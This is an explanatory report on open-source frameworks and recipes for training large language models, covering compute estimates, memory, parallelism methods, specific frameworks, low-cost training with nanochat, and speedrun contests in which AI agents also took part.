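# Open training frameworks and the spread of the ability to train large AI models

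## What does training a large language model require?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, which are numbers that start out random and are adjusted step by step during training to improve the predictions. Current models have from about a billion parameters to a trillion or more, and all but the smallest need more than one processor to train. A training framework is software that divides the work among many processors and keeps it running for weeks. For years only a few large companies had working software of this kind. Free versions are now available, along with public datasets and published recipes, which specify the model design, data mixture, settings and schedule for a training run. Universities, start-ups, national programmes and volunteer groups use them to train their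 own models.

Training a large language model requires compute, data, software and skilled people. Compute is the amount of calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. It comes from GPUs, chips that perform very many of these operations at once. The data is text split into tokens, each usually a word or part of one. The software consists of the framework and the code that prepares the data and tests the trained model. Skilled people choose the settings, notice when a training run goes wrong and fix it.

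A training team can be small. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from a company that hosts and trains open models, estimates that pretraining a model like Meta's Llama 3 now takes "two or three people", plus a few more for each further specialty. That estimate assumes the team has enough compute, a mature framework, and people who know how to use it. Software costs nothing to copy, and data costs little where licences permit, but chips and experience cannot be copied.

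### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first stage and usually the larger one. The network reads trillions of tokens and learns to predict each one from those before it. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* divides each training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the network processes a batch of text, and the framework measures the prediction error, or loss. The backward pass computes the gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. An optimizer then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. Recent training runs use batches of 4 million to 60 million tokens, so a run over 2 trillion tokens takes up to 500,000 steps.

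A pretrained model can do little except continue a text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. Developers show it examples of good answers, then often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. This stage once took little compute compared with pretraining, but it can now be a very large run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes four weeks of reinforcement learning across 10,500 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, with more than 100 million attempts at tasks. If every GPU ran throughout, that is about 7 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour).

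### How much calculation a run takes

For pretraining, a short rule gives the compute:

**compute in FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens**

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an openly developed model family, credits the rule to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the rule's factor of six. For each token, the forward pass performs two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass adds four more because it needs two matrix products of the same size, one to find the gradients of the parameters and one to carry the error back to the previous layer.

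The rule leaves out attention, the mechanism that compares each token with the others in the text. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, but in a network whose layers are about 8,000 numbers wide, it takes as much as the rest of the calculation only at around 64,000 tokens. Most pretraining uses much shorter texts, so the rule is accurate enough for planning.

Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text. These are the sizes of DeepSeek LLM 7B, and close to those of the first model in *OLMo* (2024), which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained on 2.46 trillion tokens. The rule gives

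6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 58,000 hours for this computation, or more than six and a half years. With 256 of these GPUs, the run would take about 9.5 days.

Two trillion tokens is a lot for a model of this size. The research group EleutherAI explains that, under the "Chinchilla" rule, training a model to a given quality costs least at about 20 tokens per parameter, or 140 billion tokens here. But the rule covers only the cost of training. A small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a larger one of the same quality, and developers have gone far past the ratio. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens, or more than 3,600 per parameter.

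The example uses the speed a run achieves in practice, which is lower than the theoretical speed manufacturers advertise because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilisation is the share of the theoretical speed that a run achieves. Hugging Face assumed 30 percent utilisation when planning SmolLM3, or 216 trillion operations a second per Nvidia H100. At that speed, the 7-billion example would take 108,000 GPU-hours. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 43 percent for a 7-billion model, with each GPU processing 7,700 tokens a second, so 2 trillion tokens would take about 72,000 GPU-hours. The example's figure of 58,000 GPU-hours therefore describes an efficient run, and a team with a poorly tuned set-up can need nearly twice as many.

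It also covers only the final run. SmolLM3's main run took 276,480 GPU-hours, and trial runs, debugging and a restart took another 161,280.

### Why one GPU does not suffice

Even a team with six years to spare could not train the example model on one GPU in the ordinary way, because it would not fit in memory. Merely running a finished 7-billion model takes about 2 bytes per parameter, or 14 gigabytes (GB) plus some overhead, which a good gaming card can hold. Training needs about eight times as much. The usual method, mixed-precision training, does most of its arithmetic in 16-bit numbers and keeps a more exact 32-bit copy of the parameters for the updates. The usual optimizer, Adam, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. *ZeRO* (2019), the paper that introduced the sharding method below, adds up the bytes for each parameter:

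- 2 for the 16-bit parameter
- 2 for its gradient
- 4 for the 32-bit copy
- 8 for Adam's two averages

The total is 16 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this conventional figure. A model with seven billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB, but an H100 has only 80 GB of memory. Some frameworks also keep a 32-bit copy of the gradients, which raises the total to 140 GB.

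Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses again. They grow with the batch size and the length of the text, and for long texts they can take up more memory than everything else. To save memory, a framework can discard them and recompute them when needed. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that full recomputation on Ai2's framework cut peak memory by about a quarter and speed by about a fifth.

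### Ways to divide the work

**Data parallelism** is the simplest method. Every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The GPUs then average their gradients so that all copies make the same update. Splitting the batch speeds up training but doesn't reduce the memory each GPU needs to hold the model.

**Sharding** removes the duplicates. Each GPU stores only a slice of the parameters, gradients and optimizer values. It fetches the rest of a layer's parameters from the other GPUs when it needs them and discards them after use. With eight GPUs, each stores 14 GB instead of 112 GB, but they send each other about 50% more data than under plain data parallelism.

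**Tensor parallelism** splits individual layers across GPUs. Each GPU holds part of every weight matrix and calculates part of every product, and the GPUs combine their results in each layer. This takes so much communication that it suits only the very fast links inside one server, which typically holds eight GPUs. Hugging Face found that speed typically falls by around 43 percent when tensor parallelism spans two servers.

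**Pipeline parallelism** gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers, and each GPU passes its output to the next. The GPUs exchange much less data, and the loss from using a second server was only 14 percent in the same tests. However, some GPUs sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties. With *p* GPUs and a batch split into *m* portions, the idle time under the basic schedules equals (*p* − 1)/*m* of the useful time, or about 22 percent for 8 GPUs and 32 portions.

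**Expert parallelism** applies only to mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest open models. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In an example from Tao and colleagues, a layer has 128 experts and each token uses four. Expert parallelism places the experts on different GPUs and sends each token to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts.

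In this design, compute depends on the number of active parameters, those that each token uses, while memory depends on the total number. In a dense model, the two numbers are the same. Reflection's Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active, and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Applying the rule to the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about forty times the 7-billion example. A dense model of Beam's full size would have needed about 21 times as much compute. At 16 bytes per parameter, however, all 501.3 billion would take up about 8,000 GB, the memory of a hundred H100s. The saving in compute also does not automatically make training faster. On Ai2's earlier software, which its engineers had designed for dense models, training slowed down as they added experts, although the useful work per token barely changed.

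Large runs usually combine several ways of dividing the work among chips, and the best combination depends on the model and the network connecting the chips. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 384 GPUs, which held 192 copies of the model, each split across two GPUs by tensor parallelism. Its engineers also tried pipeline parallelism and sharding, but both slowed training for a model this small.

### What a framework does during a run

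The operator describes the run in a configuration file. One Hugging Face file, for a test model with a billion parameters, specifies training data that is 70 percent educational web text, 20 percent Python code and 10 percent mathematics. It also sets the shape of the network, the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) and how the work is divided among eight GPUs.

The framework then loads the data in a repeatable order. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, says that the same random seed, files and mixture must produce the same batch on every processor in every run. Otherwise engineers could not resume a run exactly, or tell whether a change in the loss came from their code or from the data. The framework also splits the model as the file prescribes and synchronises the gradients at each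 step, doing as much of this as possible while the chips are still calculating. It logs the loss and the speed throughout, so that someone can step in when either goes wrong.

The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which training can resume. It includes the parameters, the optimizer's averages, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator. For a 20-billion-parameter model at Argonne, the checkpoint was 232 GB, and saving it stopped training for 23.6 seconds. The pause fell to 5.4 seconds when the software copied the data from GPU memory to main memory and then wrote it to disk in the background. Some frameworks can load a checkpoint with the work divided differently among GPUs, which helps if the number available changes during a project.

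Checkpoints matter because failures are frequent in large training runs. Foreman lists 419 failures in the 54 days that Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, or roughly one every three hours; 99 percent of the recoveries were automatic. In May 2026, one of Argonne's runs stopped producing output after step 37, with no error message. A monitoring program waited half an hour, stopped the job, replaced one machine without confirmation that it was at fault, and restarted the job, all without human help.

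Writing such software from scratch takes a lot of work. Ai2's *Pretraining Repositories for Foundation Model Training* advises practitioners to consider an existing, optimised codebase, which saves compute and money as well as effort. Writing new software may be getting easier, though, since Tao and colleagues used AI tools to help develop theirs.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

How much of this a newcomer can reuse depends on what earlier developers release. The developer of a closed model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, lets people use it as a service and keeps the parameters. An open-weight model, such as Llama, Qwen or Beam, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, while the developer withholds all or part of the data and recipe. With a fully open model, such as OLMo or SmolLM3, the developer also releases the code, the recipe and either the training data or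 a way to rebuild it. (Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, draw the same three levels and call the last "open-recipe".)

| Input | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Use of the finished model only | The result of the developer's compute, as weights | The same, often with intermediate checkpoints |
| Data | None | Usually a description | The data, or a way to rebuild it |
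| Software | None for training | Code to run the model, less often to train it | Training code and configuration files |
| Skilled people | Whatever a report discloses | A technical report, sometimes a detailed one | The full recipe, but not the experience behind it |

No release includes GPUs, but open weights come closest to providing compute. Anyone who downloads Beam can start post-training from a model that has already had 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining. But weights alone do not let a researcher change the pretraining. A researcher needs a fully open release and another 58,000 GPU-hours to retrain a 7-billion-parameter model without a class of documents and see what it then fails to learn.

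## Which open training frameworks are in use?

Most open training frameworks share lower layers. PyTorch, a free library that Meta started, does a neural network's arithmetic on GPUs and passes data between them. Several projects also reuse code from Nvidia's Megatron-LM, an early framework for splitting large models, or from Microsoft's DeepSpeed, which includes the ZeRO sharding method. The five codebases in the table come from groups that wanted software they could more easily use or change.

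Four of the five are for pretraining. The fifth, torchtune, often appears in the same lists, but Meta's engineers wrote it for post-training.

| Framework | Maker | Written with | What the user edits | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | PyTorch, Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | YAML files (plain-text settings) | GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia |
| OLMo-core | Ai2 | PyTorch | A Python script | OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3 |
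| Nanotron | Hugging Face | PyTorch | A YAML file | SmolLM3 |
| Levanter | Stanford, now part of Marin | JAX | A YAML file or Python script | Marin 8B |
| torchtune | Meta | PyTorch | A YAML file | Adapts Llama, Qwen and others |

### GPT-NeoX

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. Its volunteers first wrote GPT-Neo, a library based on Google's TensorFlow, and used it to train models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. EleutherAI later retired that library and directed its users to a newer one, GPT-NeoX, with which it produced a 20-billion-parameter model in February 2022. EleutherAI's *Announcing 20B* (2022) called this the largest publicly accessible model of its kind that the group knew of. EleutherAI then used GPT-NeoX to train Pythia, a family of models in several sizes that researchers use to study how abilities develop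 during training.

GPT-NeoX combines data, tensor and pipeline parallelism and can add sharding. The user typically writes one YAML file for the model and another for the data paths, then starts the same program on every server with a single command. Two settings control how many GPUs share each layer and how many blocks the layers are divided into. The project includes ready-made configuration files for Pythia, LLaMA and other designs. Its guide, EleutherAI's *GPT-NeoX*, describes them as "generally complete, but non-optimal", since the best split depends on the user's GPUs.

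People have also run the software on an unusually wide range of machines, including commercial clouds and public supercomputers such as Frontier in the United States and LUMI in Finland, which have AMD chips instead of Nvidia's.

An old framework with well-known models can be an advantage in an experiment. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studied what happens when developers remove hazardous text from pretraining data, so the researchers needed models that differed only in their data. They copied the design of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model and used GPT-NeoX to train on a public web dataset of about 500 billion tokens, using 128 H100s. They did not have to design a network or write a training loop, and they could compare their results with years of work on Pythia. The compute contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000.

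Work on GPT-NeoX has slowed, however. EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in 2023 and broadened its focus as other groups released large models. Ecosyste.ms' *gpt-neox*, a page of repository statistics, counted 1,885 changes since the project began, of which 23 people made 73 in a year ending in 2025. Beam's *Is EleutherAI/gpt-neox still actively maintained?* (2026), from a tracking site unrelated to Reflection's model, found in August that the last change dated from 19 May and classed the project as "dying". That label is based on an automatic activity score, which cannot show whether the code still works. But the guide specifies Python 3.8, a version of the programming language that stopped receiving security fixes in 2024, and according to the guide, some of the libraries GPT-NeoX needs do not work with Python 3.10 or later. A new team in late 2026 would have little reason to choose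 GPT-NeoX, except to repeat or extend earlier work.

### A first run with OLMo-core

Ai2 has a stronger reason to keep its framework working, because it uses the code it publishes for its own most important training runs. One of these runs produced OLMo 2 32B, which was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025), it was the first fully open model to beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic tests. Olmo 3 followed later that year, and in 2026 Tao and colleagues extended OLMo-core to train mixture-of-experts models faster.

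Ai2's *All-in-one for researchers*, a tutorial for newcomers, starts with a 271-million-parameter model on two older Nvidia GPUs (A100s with 40 GB of memory each). At 16 bytes per parameter, the model needs about 4.3 GB plus activations, so it would fit on either GPU alone. The second GPU is useful only for processing more text at once.

The user first makes a personal copy of the code, as Ai2 recommends for quick experiments, and downloads it. They then create a separate Python environment, install the version of PyTorch that suits their machine, and install OLMo-core with one command.

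The settings are near the top of a Python script. They fall into groups for the model, the dataset, the data loader, the optimizer and the trainer, which runs the training loop. To train a different model, such as the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the user replaces a few lines. For smaller changes, the user can add a new value for any setting to the launch command instead of editing the script. A "dry run" option lets the user confirm that these changes have taken effect before training starts.

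On a machine with two GPUs, the launch command begins like this:

`torchrun --nproc-per-node=2 src/examples/llm/train.py tutorial-run-01`

The program torchrun, which comes with PyTorch, starts one copy of the script for each GPU. The rest of the command specifies a folder for results, another for cached data, and step 100 as the stopping point. Training uses part of C4, a public collection of web text, and finishes within a few minutes.

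The tutorial turns off evaluation and checkpoints to save time. If the user removes the option that disables checkpoints, the trainer saves them in the results folder. When the script restarts, it first checks that folder and resumes from any checkpoint there. If the folder has none, the script can load one from another location, which is how a user fine-tunes an existing model. Weights in Hugging Face's format must be converted first. A separate setting controls whether the script also restores its position in the data, which makes sense only if the run continues on the same dataset.

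### From two GPUs to hundreds

For models with a billion parameters or more, Ai2 recommends sharding instead of plain data parallelism, and switching requires changing only one setting. With many servers, a hybrid may work better. Each server holds a complete copy of the model, divided among its own GPUs. The GPUs fetch parameters over the fast links inside the server, and mainly gradients cross the slower network outside. Wolfe explains in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that Ai2 used this arrangement for Olmo 3. Pretraining ran on 1,024 H100s in 128 servers, so there were 128 copies of the model, and each GPU processed one sequence of text per step.

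Ai2 advises adding other methods only when memory runs out. It recommends first choosing the largest portion of the batch that fits on each GPU. If even a single sequence doesn't fit, it suggests recomputing a small share of the activations. Users can also try tensor parallelism or context parallelism, which divides one long text among several GPUs. Ai2 says these guidelines should suffice for dense models of up to 70 billion parameters. Pipeline parallelism, which GPT-NeoX has long included, is still experimental in OLMo-core.

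A larger model also needs a different learning rate, which the user has to find because the tutorial doesn't give it. For a long run, the user has to turn checkpoints and evaluation back on. Ai2's staff start their jobs through Beaker, the institute's system for sharing its GPUs, and some scripts in the repository work only there. Outsiders have to use the public versions of those scripts and start them through their own cluster's scheduler.

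The user can then compare the speed of the run with published figures. Ai2's *OLMo-core* lists 10,000 tokens a second per H100 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. At that rate, 2 trillion tokens would take about 55,600 GPU-hours, close to the 58,000 in the earlier example. Doing most of the matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers raises the speed to 13,000 tokens a second and cuts the total to about 42,700 GPU-hours. If the run is much slower on similar hardware, the tutorial suggests first checking whether the GPUs are waiting for data.

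### Nanotron and Levanter

Hugging Face wrote Nanotron for its own pretraining and kept it much smaller than Megatron-LM. It supports data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, which the user sets in one YAML file. The test configuration described earlier is one of these files. Hugging Face also trained SmolLM3 with Nanotron, and needed to set only a few numbers in the file to divide the model among its GPUs. It used Nanotron for the speed tests in *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* too, so a new user can start from many combinations of settings whose speed has already been measured.

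Levanter comes from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Ai2 lists Levanter's goals as legibility, scalability and reproducibility. Levanter uses JAX, a Google library that runs on Google's TPU chips as well as on GPUs. Users name each dimension of the data, such as "batch" or "embed", and state which dimensions to divide among the chips. The JAX compiler then works out what the chips must send each other. In most PyTorch frameworks, engineers write much of the code for this communication themselves.

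The developers also designed Levanter so that the same configuration gives exactly the same result, even if a run stops and resumes. This matters to academic groups, which often use cheap or donated chips that the owner can take back at any moment.

Levanter is now part of Marin, an open project that started at Stanford. Marin trains models in public and discusses its experiments on GitHub. Its codebase also covers the work before and after training, with a Python script that sets out an experiment from the raw data to the final tests. Marin released an early model, Marin 8B, in 2025.

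### torchtune and torchforge

Meta's PyTorch team began torchtune in late 2023, when the price of rented GPUs kept many people from fine-tuning models. PyTorch's launch announcement in April 2024 presented it as a library for fine-tuning. torchtune had more than 150 contributors and eventually offered 21 "recipes", each a script for one training method. Some recipes train a model on example answers, and others use preferences or reinforcement learning. The user picks a recipe and a YAML file that names the model, the dataset and the optimizer. For large models, torchtune offers sharding and tensor parallelism, with expert parallelism for mixture-of-experts models.

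In 2025 ebsmothers, a torchtune maintainer, announced in *The future of torchtune* that the team was stopping active development "effective immediately". The team would continue to provide critical bug fixes and security patches during 2025 but would add no new features. ebsmothers attributed the decision to the growing scale of training and new interest in agents and reinforcement learning, and promised a new product in a separate repository.

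A full description of torchtune appeared only after this, in May 2026. *torchtune* (Obozov, Griot and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two popular alternatives, Axolotl and Unsloth. One test used LoRA, which reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of added ones. With an 8-billion-parameter model on a single H100, torchtune processed 2,745 tokens a second, Unsloth 1,836 and Axolotl 1,609. Unsloth used slightly less memory than torchtune, and Axolotl used much more.

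The paper's main technique saves memory during full fine-tuning. Frameworks normally calculate the gradients of all the parameters and keep them until the optimizer runs. torchtune can update each parameter as soon as its gradient is ready and then delete the gradient. With Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on eight H100s, this raised the speed from 129 to 352 tokens a second per GPU, while Axolotl ran out of memory. Part of the gain probably comes from a larger batch size, because each GPU processed 16 sequences at a time with the technique and 2 without it. Obozov and colleagues write that the technique made the 70-billion-parameter run feasible, but in their results the model already fitted in memory without it when torchtune recomputed activations, at about a third of the speed.

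The promised successor was torchforge, a reinforcement learning library that PyTorch's *Introducing torchforge* (2025) announced on 22 October. The team wanted to let researchers change a learning method without rewriting the code that coordinates the GPUs. PyTorch's *torchforge*, the project's guide, told users to expect bugs and missing features. By mid-2026, SourcePulse's *torchforge*, a third-party summary of the repository, stated that Meta had paused development and consolidated the work into TorchTitan, PyTorch's own pretraining framework. PyTorch's engineers posted regularly about improvements to TorchTitan that summer, which fits this account.

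Anyone who had built on Meta's post-training software therefore faced two changes of direction in about a year. The torchtune code is still public, and anyone willing to do the work may continue developing it under its licence.

### Building on a framework

SwaFlow, a set of models released in November 2026, shows how much a research group can now reuse from others. In *SwaFlow*, Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026) set out to study an unusual kind of language model, which receives a whole passage with every token blurred by noise and learns to recover the original text rather than predict the next token. Earlier public models of this family had only about 0.1 billion parameters, and their developers had released at most the finished weights, so nobody could see how such models change as they grow.

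The group, based at the Institute of Science Tokyo and two national institutes in Japan, used the TorchTitan framework, Ai2's Dolma 3 Mix dataset and the tokenizer from Hugging Face's SmolLM2. The researchers wrote the new training objective and the network it needs themselves. They trained models of 150 million to 3 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens each, using up to 256 H200 GPUs. For comparison, they trained ordinary next-token models at the three smaller sizes on the same data in the same order.

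The release includes 386 checkpoints and code that can rebuild the order of the training data from a single starting number, so researchers can identify the documents the model had been trained on at any checkpoint. A run resumed from a checkpoint won't exactly reproduce the original, because the checkpoints omit the state of the random-number generator and the resumed run will draw different noise.

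The models are weak. The final one, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, averaged 43.4 percent on multiple-choice tests where guessing would score 37.5 percent. The ordinary 150-million-parameter model scored 48.1 percent after training on half as many tokens. But Oba and colleagues intended the suite for research, and they could test an unproven idea at this scale without building a training system.

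Open releases also give framework developers something to test against. In a September 2026 post on *Distributed*, PyTorch's page of engineering posts, Ruisi Zhang used TorchTitan to reproduce 23 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining loss curve. The run took four days on 512 H100s, or about 49,000 GPU-hours, and the whole curve would take about 17 days at the same pace. Zhang could make this comparison because Ai2 had published the data, the recipe and the *Olmo 3* training logs. If the curves had diverged, that would have pointed to an error in TorchTitan or its settings.

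### What is left to the team

A new team that adopts one of these frameworks doesn't have to write its own, and it gets configurations that have already produced working models. But it still has to make the software run well on its own machines.

Just starting a training run can take some effort. Many clusters have their own schedulers, and EleutherAI had to add code to DeepSpeed before GPT-NeoX would start on Summit, an American supercomputer. Users with their own data must also convert it into the format the framework reads, which for GPT-NeoX means turning text into files of tokens before training begins.

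Other faults appear only when many GPUs work together. GPUs run their calculations in the background while the main program moves on, so an error message often points to the wrong line of code. Ai2 recommends forcing the calculations to run one at a time to find the real source, and trying to reproduce the fault in a single process. If the fault appears only with several GPUs, the user may have to write a special test. The framework helps with debugging, but someone on the team must understand the code well enough to do it.

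A team also has to consider how long the framework will be maintained. EleutherAI kept the old version of GPT-NeoX that it had used to train GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia, so that others could still use it after the main code changed. Any team can also save the version of the framework it uses and finish a project after the maintainers have left, but it will have to fix the code itself when a new chip or a new version of PyTorch doesn't work with it.

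## How cheaply can a complete model be trained?

Anyone who rents an eight-GPU server can train a chatbot from scratch for less than $100. It will be about as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. An experienced team with its own GPUs can use several thousand dollars of compute to match some of the small models that companies released in 2024.

### Code small enough to read

The frameworks in the previous section are large because they have to handle many kinds of models and machines. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found OpenAI, has written much smaller codebases for people who want to learn how training works. nanoGPT is a short PyTorch program that pretrains models with GPT-2's design. llm.c does the same in C and includes a PyTorch version.

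nanochat, which Karpathy released in October 2025, covers everything from raw text to a finished chatbot. It has about 8,000 lines of code, mostly Python, according to the developer and blogger Willison (2025), in *nanochat*. The code trains a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and then pretrains the network, fine-tunes it on example conversations and tests it. Reinforcement learning is an optional extra. At the end the user can talk to the model on a web page. Karpathy suggested renting eight H100s at about $24 an hour, so a basic four-hour run costs about $100.

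The nanochat documentation puts the compute for a GPT-2-grade model at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 2,000 times less than the 7-billion-parameter example needs. It compares the model to a "kindergartener". The model can write stories and answer simple questions, but it is mainly useful for learning. A user can read all the code that turns raw text into a chatbot, change a line and see the effect the same day. Because everything runs on one server, the user learns little about the problems of making hundreds of GPUs work together.

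These costs have fallen quickly. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week. In January 2026, nanochat beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, after 3.04 hours of training that cost about $73. That is a 600-fold reduction in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Some of the reduction comes from cheaper and faster chips. Two analyses cited by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) estimate that the computation needed has fallen by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

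### The speedruns

Many of nanochat's improvements came from *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public web dataset. That loss is equivalent to choosing each token from about 27 equally likely ones. Karpathy's llm.c had trained the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to this loss in 45 minutes.

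Contestants may change almost anything except the stream of training and test tokens. They may not use certain compiler settings, which save a few seconds of training but can take half an hour to prepare. Because the loss varies slightly between runs, they must submit enough runs to show with statistical confidence (p < 0.01) that the average loss meets the target.

| Date | Time in minutes | Main change |
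|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 | llm.c baseline |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 | Better learning rate and encoding of word positions |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new optimizer |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 (previously 22.3) | Newer network design |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 (previously 7.2) | Faster attention over much longer texts |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 | Several changes to attention and Muon |
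| March 2026 | 1.43 | The 77th record |
| May 2026 | 1.35 | A learned correction to attention |
| June 2026 | 1.29 | Changes by an automated AI system |

By early 2025 training was 15 times faster and used 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. The GPUs were therefore processing tokens at roughly the same speed as before, so almost all of the speedup came from the model learning more from each token.

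Most of the speed-up came from known techniques. METR used an AI coding tool to help classify the first 77 records, which came from 36 contributors, by the source of their ideas. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of earlier work another 3.0 times, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6 times. These multiply to the total speed-up of about 31 times. Inventions became more common later, after contestants had already used much of the published research.

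The remaining gains are small. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) recounts taking 0.6 seconds off the record in May 2026 with two other Yale students. They tried a couple of dozen ideas, most of which made things worse. The one that worked changes attention, where part of each token's output repeats information the network already has about that token. Their version subtracts some of this part, and the network learns how much to subtract in each of 36 places.

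This lowered the loss enough to shorten the training schedule from 1,440 steps to 1,410. Ten 1,410-step runs without the change averaged a loss of 3.283 and missed the target, while ten with it averaged 3.279.

To enter Karpathy's own list, "time to GPT-2", a model must beat GPT-2's full CORE score after training on the same kind of server. The nanochat rules also call for readable code and for changes that work across model sizes, so contestants can't tune for just one. The first nanochat entry took 3.04 hours on 29 January 2026, and by 4 March the record was 2.02 hours. The largest cut, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, came from switching to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset. Modded-nanoGPT's rules forbid changing the dataset, so its times don't include gains from better data.

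### AI agents join in

In 2025, AI agents had trouble even repeating what the contestants had done. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned the contest's history into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent received the code for one record and tried to match the next record. Some agents also got hints, ranging from pseudocode to a description like a short research paper, but they still struggled.

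By April 2026, four official records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, though many recent human records were no deeper. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed. The records do not show how many attempts failed or how much guidance people gave the agents.

In another version of the contest, contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings, and the winner is whoever reaches the target in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment in which staff at the AI company Prime Intellect let Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 work on this version on idle GPUs for about two weeks. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 H200-hours. Opus reached the target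 in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, both beating the human record of 2,990. But both relied heavily on methods that people had just posted, and staff intervened about 100 times. When staff required the agents to use only new ideas, neither improved on the baseline.

Prime Intellect's later experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, compared 18 models in 153 runs without internet access. Claude Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in 8.7 days, while the best human claim was 2,600. GPT-5.5 only got down to 3,234. This suggests that it had gained a lot from other people's submissions in the first experiment, although it had also had far more time and compute there.

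None of the agents found a fundamentally new method. Most proposed similar ideas, and the best models did better because they tested those ideas more carefully. They repeated borderline results with different random starting points and retried failed ideas after changing the rest of the recipe. Weaker models often rejected an idea after a single run, or after a crash that their own code had caused.

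An automated system has since taken the main record too. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that software from the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, though Wang (2026) gives the new time as 77.34 seconds. When the system started from a slow version that took about 15 minutes, it reached 185 seconds within a few days, close to the best human time of May 2025. In a speedrun, an agent can find out within minutes whether an idea works, which may take weeks in a large training job.

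### How Muon works

Muon, the contest's best-known invention, is an optimizer that works on a whole weight matrix at once, whereas optimizers such as Adam treat each parameter as a separate number. Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein introduced Muon in the October 2024 record, which cut the time by a fifth.

The gradient of a weight matrix is usually much stronger in some directions than in others, so an ordinary update mostly follows the strong ones. Muon averages the gradient over recent steps and then makes all the directions about equally strong. The averaged gradient can be written as *G* = *USV*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* describe the directions and *S* contains their strengths, and Muon replaces it with approximately *UV*ᵀ.

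Calculating *U* and *V* exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1 and applies a formula five times, using only matrix multiplications. Each round changes a strength *s* to

3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵.

Over five rounds, a direction with strength 0.1 goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. One with strength 0.9 ends at 0.68. The first started one-ninth as strong as the second, but they end almost equal. Jordan found that the remaining differences matter little, so the result does not have to be exact.

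In the speedrun, the model learned about 1.5 times as much from each token with Muon as with Adam, and Muon added less than 2 percent to the running time. Muon also needs less memory because it keeps one running average per parameter instead of two.

### From speedruns to large runs

In October 2024 Jordan applied the contest's recipe to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the usual size. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline. Because the run used the whole recipe, the result does not show how much Muon contributed.

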